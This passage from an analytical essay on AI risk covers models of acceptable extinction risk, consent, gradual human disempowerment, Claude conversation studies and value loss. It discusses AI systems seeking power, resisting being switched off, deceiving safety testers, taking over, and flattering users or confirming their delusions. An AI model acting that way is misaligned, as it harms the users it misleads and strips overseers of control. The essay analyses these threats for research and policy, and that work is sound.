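Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence goes further in this direction, because it measures the benefits mainly in years of life. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. An immediate launch with a probability p of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

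(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any p below about 97%. With more modest medicine that added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

Those limits apply to a choice between now and never, and much smaller risks justify a delay when people can wait. Bostrom calculates that if the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people alive today do best to wait about eight months. If it starts at 50%, they should wait more than nine years. Very slow and very fast research both favour a short wait, because slow research barely lowers the risk and fast research soon removes most of it.

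The advice changes completely if we count everyone who could ever live, as Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" did. In the case where the risk starts at 20%, 50 years of research would reduce it to about 0.1%, which by that standard easily justifies the delay. But at the death rate Bostrom assumes, about 70% of the people alive today would die during those 50 years.

Bostrom originally meant to cover both perspectives in the 2026 paper, but says the analysis for future generations may never get done. Häggström argues that Bostrom must take responsibility for which analysis he publishes first, since policymakers may act on it before the other one exists.

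But counting future people doesn't always favour caution. When Jones gives more weight to the future in his second model, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves lifespans alone, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI doubles them. This is partly because he holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. His planner also can't wait. Refusing AI denies the longer lives to every future generation, whereas in "Astronomical Waste" a delay only postpones the benefits. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to hold AI back until researchers can make it safer, and to apply calculations like his only once the risk won't fall any further.

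Bostrom's 97% also depends on treating 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40, yet few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He therefore repeats the analysis with each extra year worth less than the one before, at a rate taken from health economics, and finds somewhat longer waits but much the same pattern. Somebody who thinks that life past about 70 adds little would want a much longer delay. Bostrom suspects that people who hold this view are confusing old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it, and he notes that many old people want more time even now. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

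### Whether extinction has a price

All of these calculations put a finite value on human extinction, but some readers will think that no amount of wealth or medicine could compensate for it.

Treating extinction as infinitely bad is a problem because every option carries some risk of it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. If extinction were infinitely bad, the best course would be the one with the lowest total risk of extinction. That course could still include advanced AI, because a world without it would still face engineered plagues and nuclear war.

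A finite price can still be very high. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that at this rate the average American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than annual US GDP per person.

But that price comes from small risks to separate individuals, and it may not apply to a risk that everyone shares. Jones admits that his model treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, although many people feel the two are different. Bostrom notes that p in his simple model can likewise stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the share of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would therefore do about as well as one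 with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Hardly anyone would approve of the first launch, so most people must care about something that average life expectancy leaves out.

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker argues that stopping AI altogether would be worse than accepting a substantial risk of extinction. He describes extinction as a reshuffling of deaths that were going to happen anyway. That description works only if people who would have been born later count for nothing. Even for people alive now, it matters a great deal whether they die next year or in 40 years.

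The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name their "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction from AI that they would accept. Häggström reports that Aaronson's own is 2%, because humanity faces so many other threats, which AI might help with. Häggström declines to name his, but warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

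### When tiny probabilities take over

Expected value can also give strange results when a probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. Häggström considers an AI release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which seems high for one product. Including the 10^16 future people that Bostrom has cautiously estimated Earth could support raises the toll to 10 billion. With some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which assume humanity spreads through space, even a probability of 10^−30 gives trillions of expected deaths, so taking the calculation literally would rule out everyday acts such as crossing the street.

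This resembles Pascal's Wager, in which a small chance of infinite reward outweighs every ordinary consideration, and decision theorists have no agreed way to deal with it. The same problem arises with the benefits of AI. In Jones's second model, if γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is infinitely good, and the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists commonly assume a γ above 1, which puts a ceiling on welfare. Limiting how good or bad an outcome can be would stop tiny probabilities from determining the verdict, but someone would have to choose the limits.

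The problem matters much less if the risk from AI is large than if it is one in a billion. Häggström thinks the risk is now well above 10%, so he sees no need to rely on tiny probabilities or on people living a million years from now. He calls arguments about the far future "an impractical detour" when the people alive now are in danger.

### Gambling with other people's lives

Häggström's paper opens with a taxi approaching a drawbridge that has begun to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver at least asks them. Häggström observes that AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

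Häggström concedes that medicine's rule of informed consent doesn't transfer easily to technology. If every person had a veto, one objector could block any large project, and most technological progress would stop. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that an arrangement without a right to opt out should not be called informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand.

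Decker replies that people put one another at risk every day, for instance by driving to work or passing on the flu. He adds that an objector who argues about how large a risk is acceptable has already conceded that consequences decide the matter. That doesn't follow, because the size of a risk can determine whether consent is required. People can light a barbecue without asking the neighbours but need permission to store explosives in the garage. Drivers also accept similar risks from one another, under rules that legislatures have made.

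Decker believes that people alive today would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström expects the average person to find the offer absurd, even at a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. Neither offers survey evidence.

If nobody asks the public, developers and governments will decide, and they may have reasons to take more risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole, but selfish actors who valued their own survival should be willing to accept even more. An elderly leader who wants to live to see the benefits, for example, can't wait as long as humanity can.

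### Numbers that nobody can measure

Researchers estimate the probability of extinction from AI by judgement, and their estimates differ widely. Häggström recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They found this very unlikely but wrote that further work was highly desirable, and the test went ahead. He wants AI developers to demonstrate that the risk is small before they release a system, but doubts that current safety tests can do this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation and a capable system might deceive its testers. By that standard, developers would have to wait. Bostrom would answer that waiting also has victims, so a rule for acting on poor evidence still has to weigh the danger of releasing a system against the danger of waiting.

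Rough numbers are sometimes enough to tell whether the expected value is positive. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the probability of extinction, the worst outcome, changes while the other four outcomes keep their relative probabilities. If extinction has a value of −100, the expected value stays positive until the probability of extinction reaches about 20%. At −1,000 the limit is 2.4%, and at −10,000 it is 0.24%. Someone who knows only that the risk is between 5% and 15% can therefore conclude that the expected value is positive at −100 and negative at −1,000. They can't tell which it is only if their value for extinction lies somewhere between those two, for example at −220.

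Jones (2025) uses a similar method to ask how much a country should spend on making AI safer, assuming that someone will build it. He draws the risk at random between 0% and 2%, and also varies how much of that risk can be removed and how effective the spending would be. In most cases it is worth spending at least 1% of national income every year for about a decade, even if future generations count for nothing, and the best amount averages above 8% across all cases. Spending nothing is best mainly when the risk is low and the money would do little to reduce it. Someone who can't say whether AI's benefits justify its risks may therefore still have good reason to spend money on reducing those risks.

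## What does it mean for humanity to lose power to AI?

In discussions of AI, "power" usually means the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is a source of power because it helps with almost any goal. Knowledge, weapons, allies and votes are also sources of power. People can have power without using it, like a company board that could dismiss the chief executive but never does.

The claim that humanity may lose power to AI could mean that humans will have fewer options than before, that they will have less power than AI systems, that they won't be able to take back control, or that a few people will use AI to rule the rest. Any of these can happen without the others.

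| Imagined future | Fewer options than before | Less power than AI | No way to take back control | A few people rule the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems settle the galaxy and leave a prosperous Earth to humans | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voters let AI run the economy for ten years, but can end the trial at any time | No | Only in the economy | No | No |
| Fifty people own all advanced AI, which obeys them | Yes, for most people | Yes, for most people | Yes, for most people | Yes |
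| Faulty AI software wrecks the world's power grids, and AI along with them | Yes | No | No | No |

In the first future, people might live longer and travel further than anyone does today, but have no say in how most of civilisation develops. In the last, humans lose a great deal of power and nobody gains it. The phrase "permanent and severe disempowerment" in AI Impacts' survey seems not to cover the ten-year trial. It is unclear whether it covers the fifty owners, because humans would still be in charge, but only fifty of them.

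### Powerful AI without powerless humans

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) argues that humans don't necessarily become less powerful if AI systems become very powerful, and that assuming they do confuses two kinds of power. "Power over" someone is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. "Power to" is the ability to do a wide range of things. When one person has illegitimate power over another, the other person is by definition worse placed. But when a scientist cures cancer and gets rich, both the scientist and the patients gain power to do many things.

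The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power concerns "power to". Money, energy and computers are useful for nearly any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them, but it doesn't follow that humans will have less.

Bales therefore asks what else would have to be true, and considers three ways humans could be disempowered. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who gives orders with the team's consent, and for its benefit, doesn't dominate anyone. Incapacitation means that people can no longer get the food, shelter, friendship and other things they need to build good lives. Disenfranchisement means that humanity has no influence over the course of civilisation. The future in which AI systems settle the galaxy, which is one of Bales's own examples, involves disenfranchisement without incapacitation.

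AI systems might seek power over humans to use their labour, or to stop them from switching the systems off. But a weak system couldn't take control, and a very strong one might not benefit from human labour or be threatened by human resistance. This route to disempowerment therefore requires systems of intermediate strength, which Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone". It is also most plausible if the systems would gain more by force than by trade. Countries often buy what they could try to seize, because war is expensive and the attacker may lose.

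Systems could also harm people by taking resources, even without trying to control anyone. How much they would take depends on their goals. A system built to advise on one share purchase within the next minute needs very little, while a system built to make as much money as possible, with no time limit, could always use more land and energy. In the extreme case, it would leave people without enough to live on.

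Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require AI systems that are far more capable than humans and have goals without limit. He thinks the case made by Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is fairly strong if such systems exist, but he considers the arguments for expecting such systems speculative. He concludes this even though he assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems will gain substantial power and won't care whether humans flourish. He mostly sets aside whether disempowerment would be bad, though he notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's.

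He also sets aside the possibility that many systems with modest goals could together cause an outcome that none of them aims for, which he says would need a separate paper.

### If institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose power without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or an AI system that plots against anyone. The paper gives two reasons why economies, cultures and governments satisfy people's wants as well as they do. One is that people have some deliberate control over these institutions through voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that the institutions can't run without people, so they have to keep them reasonably healthy, skilled and cooperative. The second reason is easy to overlook because no society has ever been able to do without human work.

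In the economy, people earn wages and spend them, which gives companies a reason to make what people want. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of American economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, most people lose their main source of income, and companies have less reason to serve them. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to faster competitors. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would speed up the change before AI could do all of the work.

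Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a movement that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. This limits the harm a culture can do. If AI systems write, recommend and eventually consume much of the content in circulation, a harmful idea could keep spreading no matter what happened to the people who believed it.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future with "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income and can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would need its citizens even less, and might be able to stop a protest before it began. The comparison suggests that governments with such income are more likely to ignore their citizens, but not that they always will. Norway has grown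 rich on oil and remained a democracy, though it was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its citizens.

Using one institution to repair another could leave people with less power. If a government taxed AI and paid everyone an income, citizens who once funded the state would depend on it, and the state would gain economic leverage over them just as it stopped needing them. Companies could also spend their profits from automation on lobbying and advertising, then use the resulting laws and attitudes to automate more. Kulveit and colleagues think these effects could reinforce one another until humans could no longer reverse them.

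Disempowerment can be relative, in which people may get richer while their share of influence shrinks, or absolute, in which people can't afford basic necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The argument for expecting relative disempowerment is much stronger, because it requires only that institutions respond to incentives, as they do now. Absolute disempowerment would also require governments to let people go hungry in an extremely rich economy.

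Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that societies would lose so much power without resisting. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues' argument includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, such as organised resistance. People may even react before the technology arrives, just as customers who expect a sound bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they expect people and countries that hold back to lose out to those that don't. The two sides disagree about whether resistance or this competitive pressure is stronger, and neither has measured it. Jedlička's alternative is not especially comforting either, since he expects major social conflict.

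### Owners, voters and AI representatives

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, makes more specific objections. Most assume that AI systems do what the people in charge of them want.

One is that humans will still own things. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the owners of the machines, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, anyone could copy the systems, and the resulting competition might push wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could tax whatever was left. According to the notes, though, only a small fraction of people own much capital. On this view, economic power would stay with humans but become concentrated among a few of them.

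Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could live well on income from capital, but think they could still lose control of economic decisions, because AI systems would make too many, too quickly, for anyone to follow. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. That example shows that owners can be displaced, though in this case by other humans. But ownership without control is already common. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* that many small investors hold shares through mutual funds, whose managers cast the votes.

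Voters and officials would keep their legal authority too. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while mattering less. Politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what the existing law is, and a state that doesn't need its citizens risks little by ignoring them. This reply is more convincing about ordinary voters than about the people at the top. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies, who are few enough to make a deal with each other, could all lose power if truthful AI advisers were warning them about it.

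The notes accept that everyone else might lose power this way. They include a guess, unsupported by any model, that if AI is aligned with its developers' intentions, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The notes also sketch how all humans could lose power: many AI companies compete, customers prefer assistants that flatter them, and the people who insist on honest ones become a shrinking minority.

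To someone outside the elite, a world ruled by fifty people might look much the same as one that no human controls. But the two problems have different remedies. Splitting up the ownership of AI would help prevent rule by a few people, but it could make things worse if competition is what causes humans to lose power.

Another proposal is to give every person an AI system that follows politics and business and negotiates on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such representatives, but *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay by one of these researchers, explains why they wouldn't be enough. Companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could pay for better ones. A person who sues a large company today may face better lawyers, but those lawyers are human and another human can outwit them. A cheap AI assistant would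 probably have worse odds against the most powerful system the company could buy. A company's AI systems would also work towards one set of aims, while those of a million citizens would have to reconcile a million sets. The essay concludes that people also need a state designed to empower them.

An assistant that helps its user can also take power away from other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested this in simulated grid worlds containing a user, an assistant and a bystander. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to work out and pursue the user's goal, the bystander lost power in 96% of the environments. When it tried to maximise the user's power instead, the bystander lost power in 27%. These percentages don't carry over to real societies, but the result shows that an assistant can harm a third person even when that isn't its goal.

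*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people can wait, because a slow process gives them time to notice the problem and use AI to help solve it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that by the time people act, the process will have weakened their means of correcting it. Both could be right at different times, so it would help to know how far the process has gone.

### Dependence in individual conversations

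The largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at individual users. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, but this study uses a different definition. A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

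Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into caring less about it, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

Researchers usually can't tell from a conversation what a user values or does afterwards, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's. The study also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as users saying they regretted sending a message that Claude had written. Anthropic's summary gives the rates of severe potential for disempowerment as simple fractions.

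| What the conversation could distort | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

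The last column also includes conversations with moderate potential, so its figure for actions is slightly higher than the rate of severe potential. Mild potential was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with under 1% of those about software.

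Sharma and colleagues estimate that 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases involving beliefs. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the AI, the users or the kinds of people giving feedback had changed. Users rated these conversations higher than average. Their ratings fell below average when they seemed to have acted against their own values, but not when they had come to believe something false.

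These findings are a reason to worry about some users, but they aren't evidence that humanity is losing power. The definition measures how well people understand their circumstances and act within them, whatever those are, so even a prisoner could count as empowered. It also doesn't treat every lost skill as disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues say that a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered. Ines, whose AI systems run her life, might do well on this measure if she understood her situation and it suited her values. Everybody could do well on it even if AI ran the economy and the government.

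The reverse is also possible. Thousands of people could send their partners messages written by Claude, and regret it, while employers still needed their work and governments still needed their taxes. To connect this kind of dependence to humanity's loss of power, a researcher would have to show that it affects institutions, for example because ministers defer to AI or because millions of voters take the same advice from the same model. Sharma and colleagues suggest one link: teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflected human values less well. Their study doesn't test this. It covers one week of conversations with one company's product and analyzes each conversation separately.

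### How to measure a loss of power

AI use is the easiest thing to count, but it is a poor measure of how much power people have lost to AI. Suppose two hospitals each use AI for 90% of their diagnoses. In one, doctors check the diagnoses, reject some of them, and could work without the system for a week. In the other, doctors approve every diagnosis within seconds, and nobody could take over if the system failed. A third hospital uses AI for only 1% of its decisions, but those decisions determine who gets a bed when there aren't enough. Measured by AI use alone, the first two hospitals would appear equally dependent on AI and the third hardly dependent at all.

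Kulveit and colleagues suggest more specific measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex laws have become. They also suggest tracking the shares of economic output that go to labour and to AI. Even these measures can mislead. For example, labour's share would fall if people retired early on generous dividends, even if they kept full control of their governments. Kulveit and colleagues' open research questions include how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

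A better measure might compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) does this for one person who takes advice from an AI system. In simplified form, its index is

disempowerment = value the person could secure alone − expected value with the AI's advice.

Both values use the goals the person had at the start. If someone could reach 70 alone and expects to reach 60 with advice, the index is 10. If advice would take them to 90, the index is −20. The index thus treats heavy use of good advice as harmless. Its weakness as a measure of power is that a benevolent AI that gave people everything they originally wanted, but let them decide nothing, would get an excellent score. The index also doesn't account for advice that changes a person's goals, which the paper leaves for future work.

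Each of the losses described at the start of this section needs its own evidence. Researchers could check whether people have fewer options by asking what people can still do without an AI system's cooperation. To find out whether control is becoming concentrated, they could count how many people would have to agree before a major AI system was retrained or switched off.

Whether people can take back control is the hardest to measure, because they may have that power and never use it. A board that chooses to keep a good chief executive looks the same as a board that couldn't dismiss one. Hospitals can run drills without their AI systems, and a government can check whether its officials could still do the work themselves. An electorate can find out only by voting for something that AI systems advise against and seeing whether it happens, which could be harmful if the advice was right.

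## What is value loss, and how does it differ from losing power?

Value loss is the amount by which the future falls short of how good it could have been. It can be large even if humans keep all the power they have now. For example, an elected world government, fully in control of its AI, might settle on a way of life that is safe, dull and unjust, and preserve it for a million years.

Value loss is the gap between the actual future and the best one humanity could realistically have reached. Judging AI's net effect instead means comparing a world with AI to today's world, or to a world without AI. Suppose today's world scores 50, the actual future scores 500 and the best feasible future scores 50,000. The actual future's score is ten times as high as today's, but humanity has still lost 99% of the value it could have had.

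### How one missing value could ruin the rest

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". He thinks human values have many parts, and that leaving out just one crucial part could make everything else worthless.

Yudkowsky imagines minds that each have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind that never gets bored might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that cares about feelings, but not about what the feelings refer to, might enjoy the sense of having helped a friend when there is no friend. A third mind might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he isn't sure such a mind is possible.

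Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence built to make paperclips wouldn't come to see that goal as a mistake, because the values that make it seem like one exist in human brains, not in the machine. Intelligence doesn't require boredom either. A system that wants the best result explores only as long as exploring helps, then repeats the best option it has found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because they happened to evolve that way.

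Others find the argument parochial and would happily leave the galaxy to beings with strange goals. Yudkowsky says he would welcome such a galaxy too. But the wish for a varied and surprising civilisation is itself a human value, so we have no particular reason to expect a future without human values to be varied or surprising.

He concludes that people can't "let go of the steering wheel". His argument requires only that whoever steers has inherited human values, although the image suggests that humans must stay in charge. An AI that had inherited those values could steer well without human control, and humans who stayed in charge might still discard a value that mattered.

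*On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust afterwards. Suppose U is a complete and correct measure of human values, and W is some unrelated goal that can never be worth more than one unit. An AI that maximises U + W will give up at most one unit of U for W. If one unit matters little, the AI will still produce a good world. The danger is leaving something out of U, which is the case that worried Yudkowsky.

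A reader's comment on the same page points out that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it. Good things might likewise appear as by-products of an AI's other goals, but the AI would produce only as much of them as those goals required.

Yudkowsky's examples all involve a single mind that pursues a fixed set of goals as far as it can. If many AI systems shared the world and each lacked a different value, some might supply the values that others lacked. That would help less if companies had trained them all in similar ways, because they might then all lack the same value.

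### How far short a good future could fall

The philosopher William MacAskill worries about a more comfortable failure. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), which opens a series of essays for a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, he uses a simple formula:

expected value of the future = chance of surviving × value of the future if we survive.

"Surviving" means avoiding any future worth roughly nothing. MacAskill measures value as a percentage of the best feasible future, and he thinks humanity should expect less than 10% if it survives. If the chance of surviving is 80% and the value of the surviving future is 10%, the expected value is 8%. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible would instead raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

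| Chance of surviving | Value if we survive | Gain from certain survival (points) | Gain from the best future (points) | Second gain ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 | 8 | 0.4 |

The first three rows use MacAskill's figures. The last row assumes that a surviving humanity can expect most of the value that is possible, which makes survival the bigger problem. MacAskill gives the two tasks roughly equal priority because he isn't sure how much anyone can do now to improve the quality of the distant future.

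Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, defends the low estimate. A "best feasible" future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a "mostly-great" future has at least half of its value. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value using gambles, setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A future is worth less than 0.5 if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain.

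They test this on a "common-sense utopia", where a hundred billion happy people live in peace and do almost anything they like, science advances, and animals suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a world could still lack most of what matters, perhaps without its inhabitants noticing:

- It might stay within one solar system, when a galaxy could hold billions of times as many good lives.
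- It might treat digital minds as property. Or it might give them votes and let them outnumber humans, which would be a disaster if there is something especially important about human values.
- It might create blissful beings with no knowledge or friends, or spend its resources on knowledge and friendship when only bliss matters.
- It might let whoever reaches other stars first keep them, and so put most of the universe in a few hands.

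One moral view may regard as right what another regards as a catastrophe, so a society can't just pick the safe option. History gives some reason to take this seriously. Most societies since farming began have practised slavery, subjugated women or punished people with great cruelty, and often even the victims didn't see that this was wrong. Many people think the present is no better, though environmentalists, socialists and opponents of abortion would each name a different catastrophe.

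Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how one flaw could remove most of the future's value by treating that value as a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each between 0 and 1. If four factors score 0.9 and the fifth scores 0.05, the average is 0.73 but the product is 0.03. If each of five factors is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, about three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48.

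*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a blog post on the series, objects that the model multiplies positive numbers, so it can't give the future a negative value. Humanity could spread suffering wildlife across the galaxy or mistreat vast numbers of digital minds, and that could be worse than an empty universe. Efforts to give humanity more power might then do harm. The post also observes that if there were hundreds of factors, the average future would be worth almost nothing, and improving it would seem astronomically more important than surviving. That looks more like a reason to distrust the model than to neglect survival, since nobody has shown that the factors are independent or that they multiply.

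### Whether the standard makes sense

The percentages also assume that people can measure how good a future is. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some reasonable moral views don't allow this. For example, someone might think a small, devout world is neither better nor worse than a vast, secular one, nor equally good, in which case "10% of the best feasible future" has no meaning for them.

People who do accept a scale may be unsure which one is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who gives equal weight to three versions of utilitarianism. One sets no limit on value and rates the common-sense utopia at 0.0001, because its value is so small compared with what is possible. The other two limit how good a future can be and rate the same utopia at 0.8. The average is about 0.53, but taking this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally important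 on all three views, which is an arbitrary choice.

They then compare a cautious plan, which will probably lead to the common-sense utopia, with a bold one that has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. With one way of aligning the three scales, the bold plan is far worse than extinction. With another, it is slightly worse than the cautious plan, and with a third it is much better.

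Another objection is that almost every future fails the test. Humanity's descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so if value has no limit and grows in proportion to resources, a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what is possible. A limit on value doesn't necessarily make the test easier. Suppose good and bad things count separately, and one solar system full of happiness gets halfway to the upper limit. One solar system full of misery might then get halfway to the lower limit, so a civilisation spread over 10²² stars could fail to be mostly great because of misery around one of them.

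Moorhouse and MacAskill found a more forgiving view, which subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, but they consider it implausible. It implies that if millions of galaxies of happiness and misery cancelled out exactly, adding one small utopia would turn a future no better than extinction into one of the best.

A doubter can use the definition in Forethought's essay to dispute its conclusion. Suppose someone can choose between the common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. If they prefer the utopia after careful thought, they rate it above 0.6. Many people would probably prefer it, and the essay acknowledges that its conclusion isn't intuitive. It replies that people who reached such a utopia would get used to it and see how much better things could be, much as people who get a pay rise soon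 want another. But wanting more doesn't show that they would risk extinction to get it.

The history of slavery shows that a society can do terrible things without noticing, but it doesn't show that a society free of such wrongs would achieve only a tenth of what is possible. That claim depends much more on how value grows with the number of people and galaxies.

### Four futures and several p(doom)s

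MacAskill's formula treats permanent disempowerment like extinction, as a future worth roughly nothing. But humans could lose power in a future that goes well, or keep it in one that goes badly. Suppose one person gives these probabilities:

| | Good world | Most value lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in charge | 50% | 15% (lasting tyranny) | 65% |
| AI in charge | 10% | 25% (worthless world) | 35% |
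| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

For simplicity, the table leaves out futures with nobody in charge, such as one in which a nuclear war kills everyone.

People in the field often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to disaster, without saying what counts as a disaster. The same person could truthfully give four different answers, depending on which outcomes they count.

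| Meaning of "doom" | p(doom) |
|---|---|
| Humans lose power and the future loses most of its value | 25% |
| Humans lose power | 35% |
| The future loses most of its value | 40% |
| Either of these happens | 50% |

A listener who hears 25% on one podcast and 50% on another might think the speaker had become much more worried, when only the definition had changed. Surveys that combine the two losses in one question are ambiguous in the same way.

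Separate probabilities for losing power and for value loss don't show how often the two happen together. A person who reports 35% for losing power and 40% for value loss might think that they almost always go together, or that they never do. In the table, the future loses most of its value in 25 of the 35 percentage points where AI is in charge, or 71%, and in 15 of the 65 where humans are, or 23%. If preventing an AI takeover gave those futures the same 23% chance of value loss as the human-run ones, the overall chance would fall from 40% to 23%, which is still more than half of the original risk.

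The labels also need definitions. Most people who live under a human tyrant have no power either, and someone who counts this as losing power would raise that figure from 35% to 50%. "Good" could mean better than today or mostly great in Moorhouse and MacAskill's sense. If only 5 of the 60 percentage points for good worlds went to mostly great ones, this person would put the chance of value loss at 95% without changing what they expect to happen.

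Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, avoided some of this confusion in 2023 by giving separate estimates for several outcomes. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces those estimates.

| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build; 7% from systems that AI builds later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive wars |
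| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from a takeover; 9% from deaths without one; 15% from other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia |

A journalist could report Christiano's p(doom) as 20%, 22% or 46%. More than half of the 46% involves no AI takeover, and only about half of the takeover risk involves most people dying within ten years. The figures are rough, and Christiano warned that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% another.

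The 46% includes the whole 22% for takeover, so it counts every takeover as a ruined future. Whether that is right depends on why human control matters and on what the AI would do with the world.

### Whether control matters in itself

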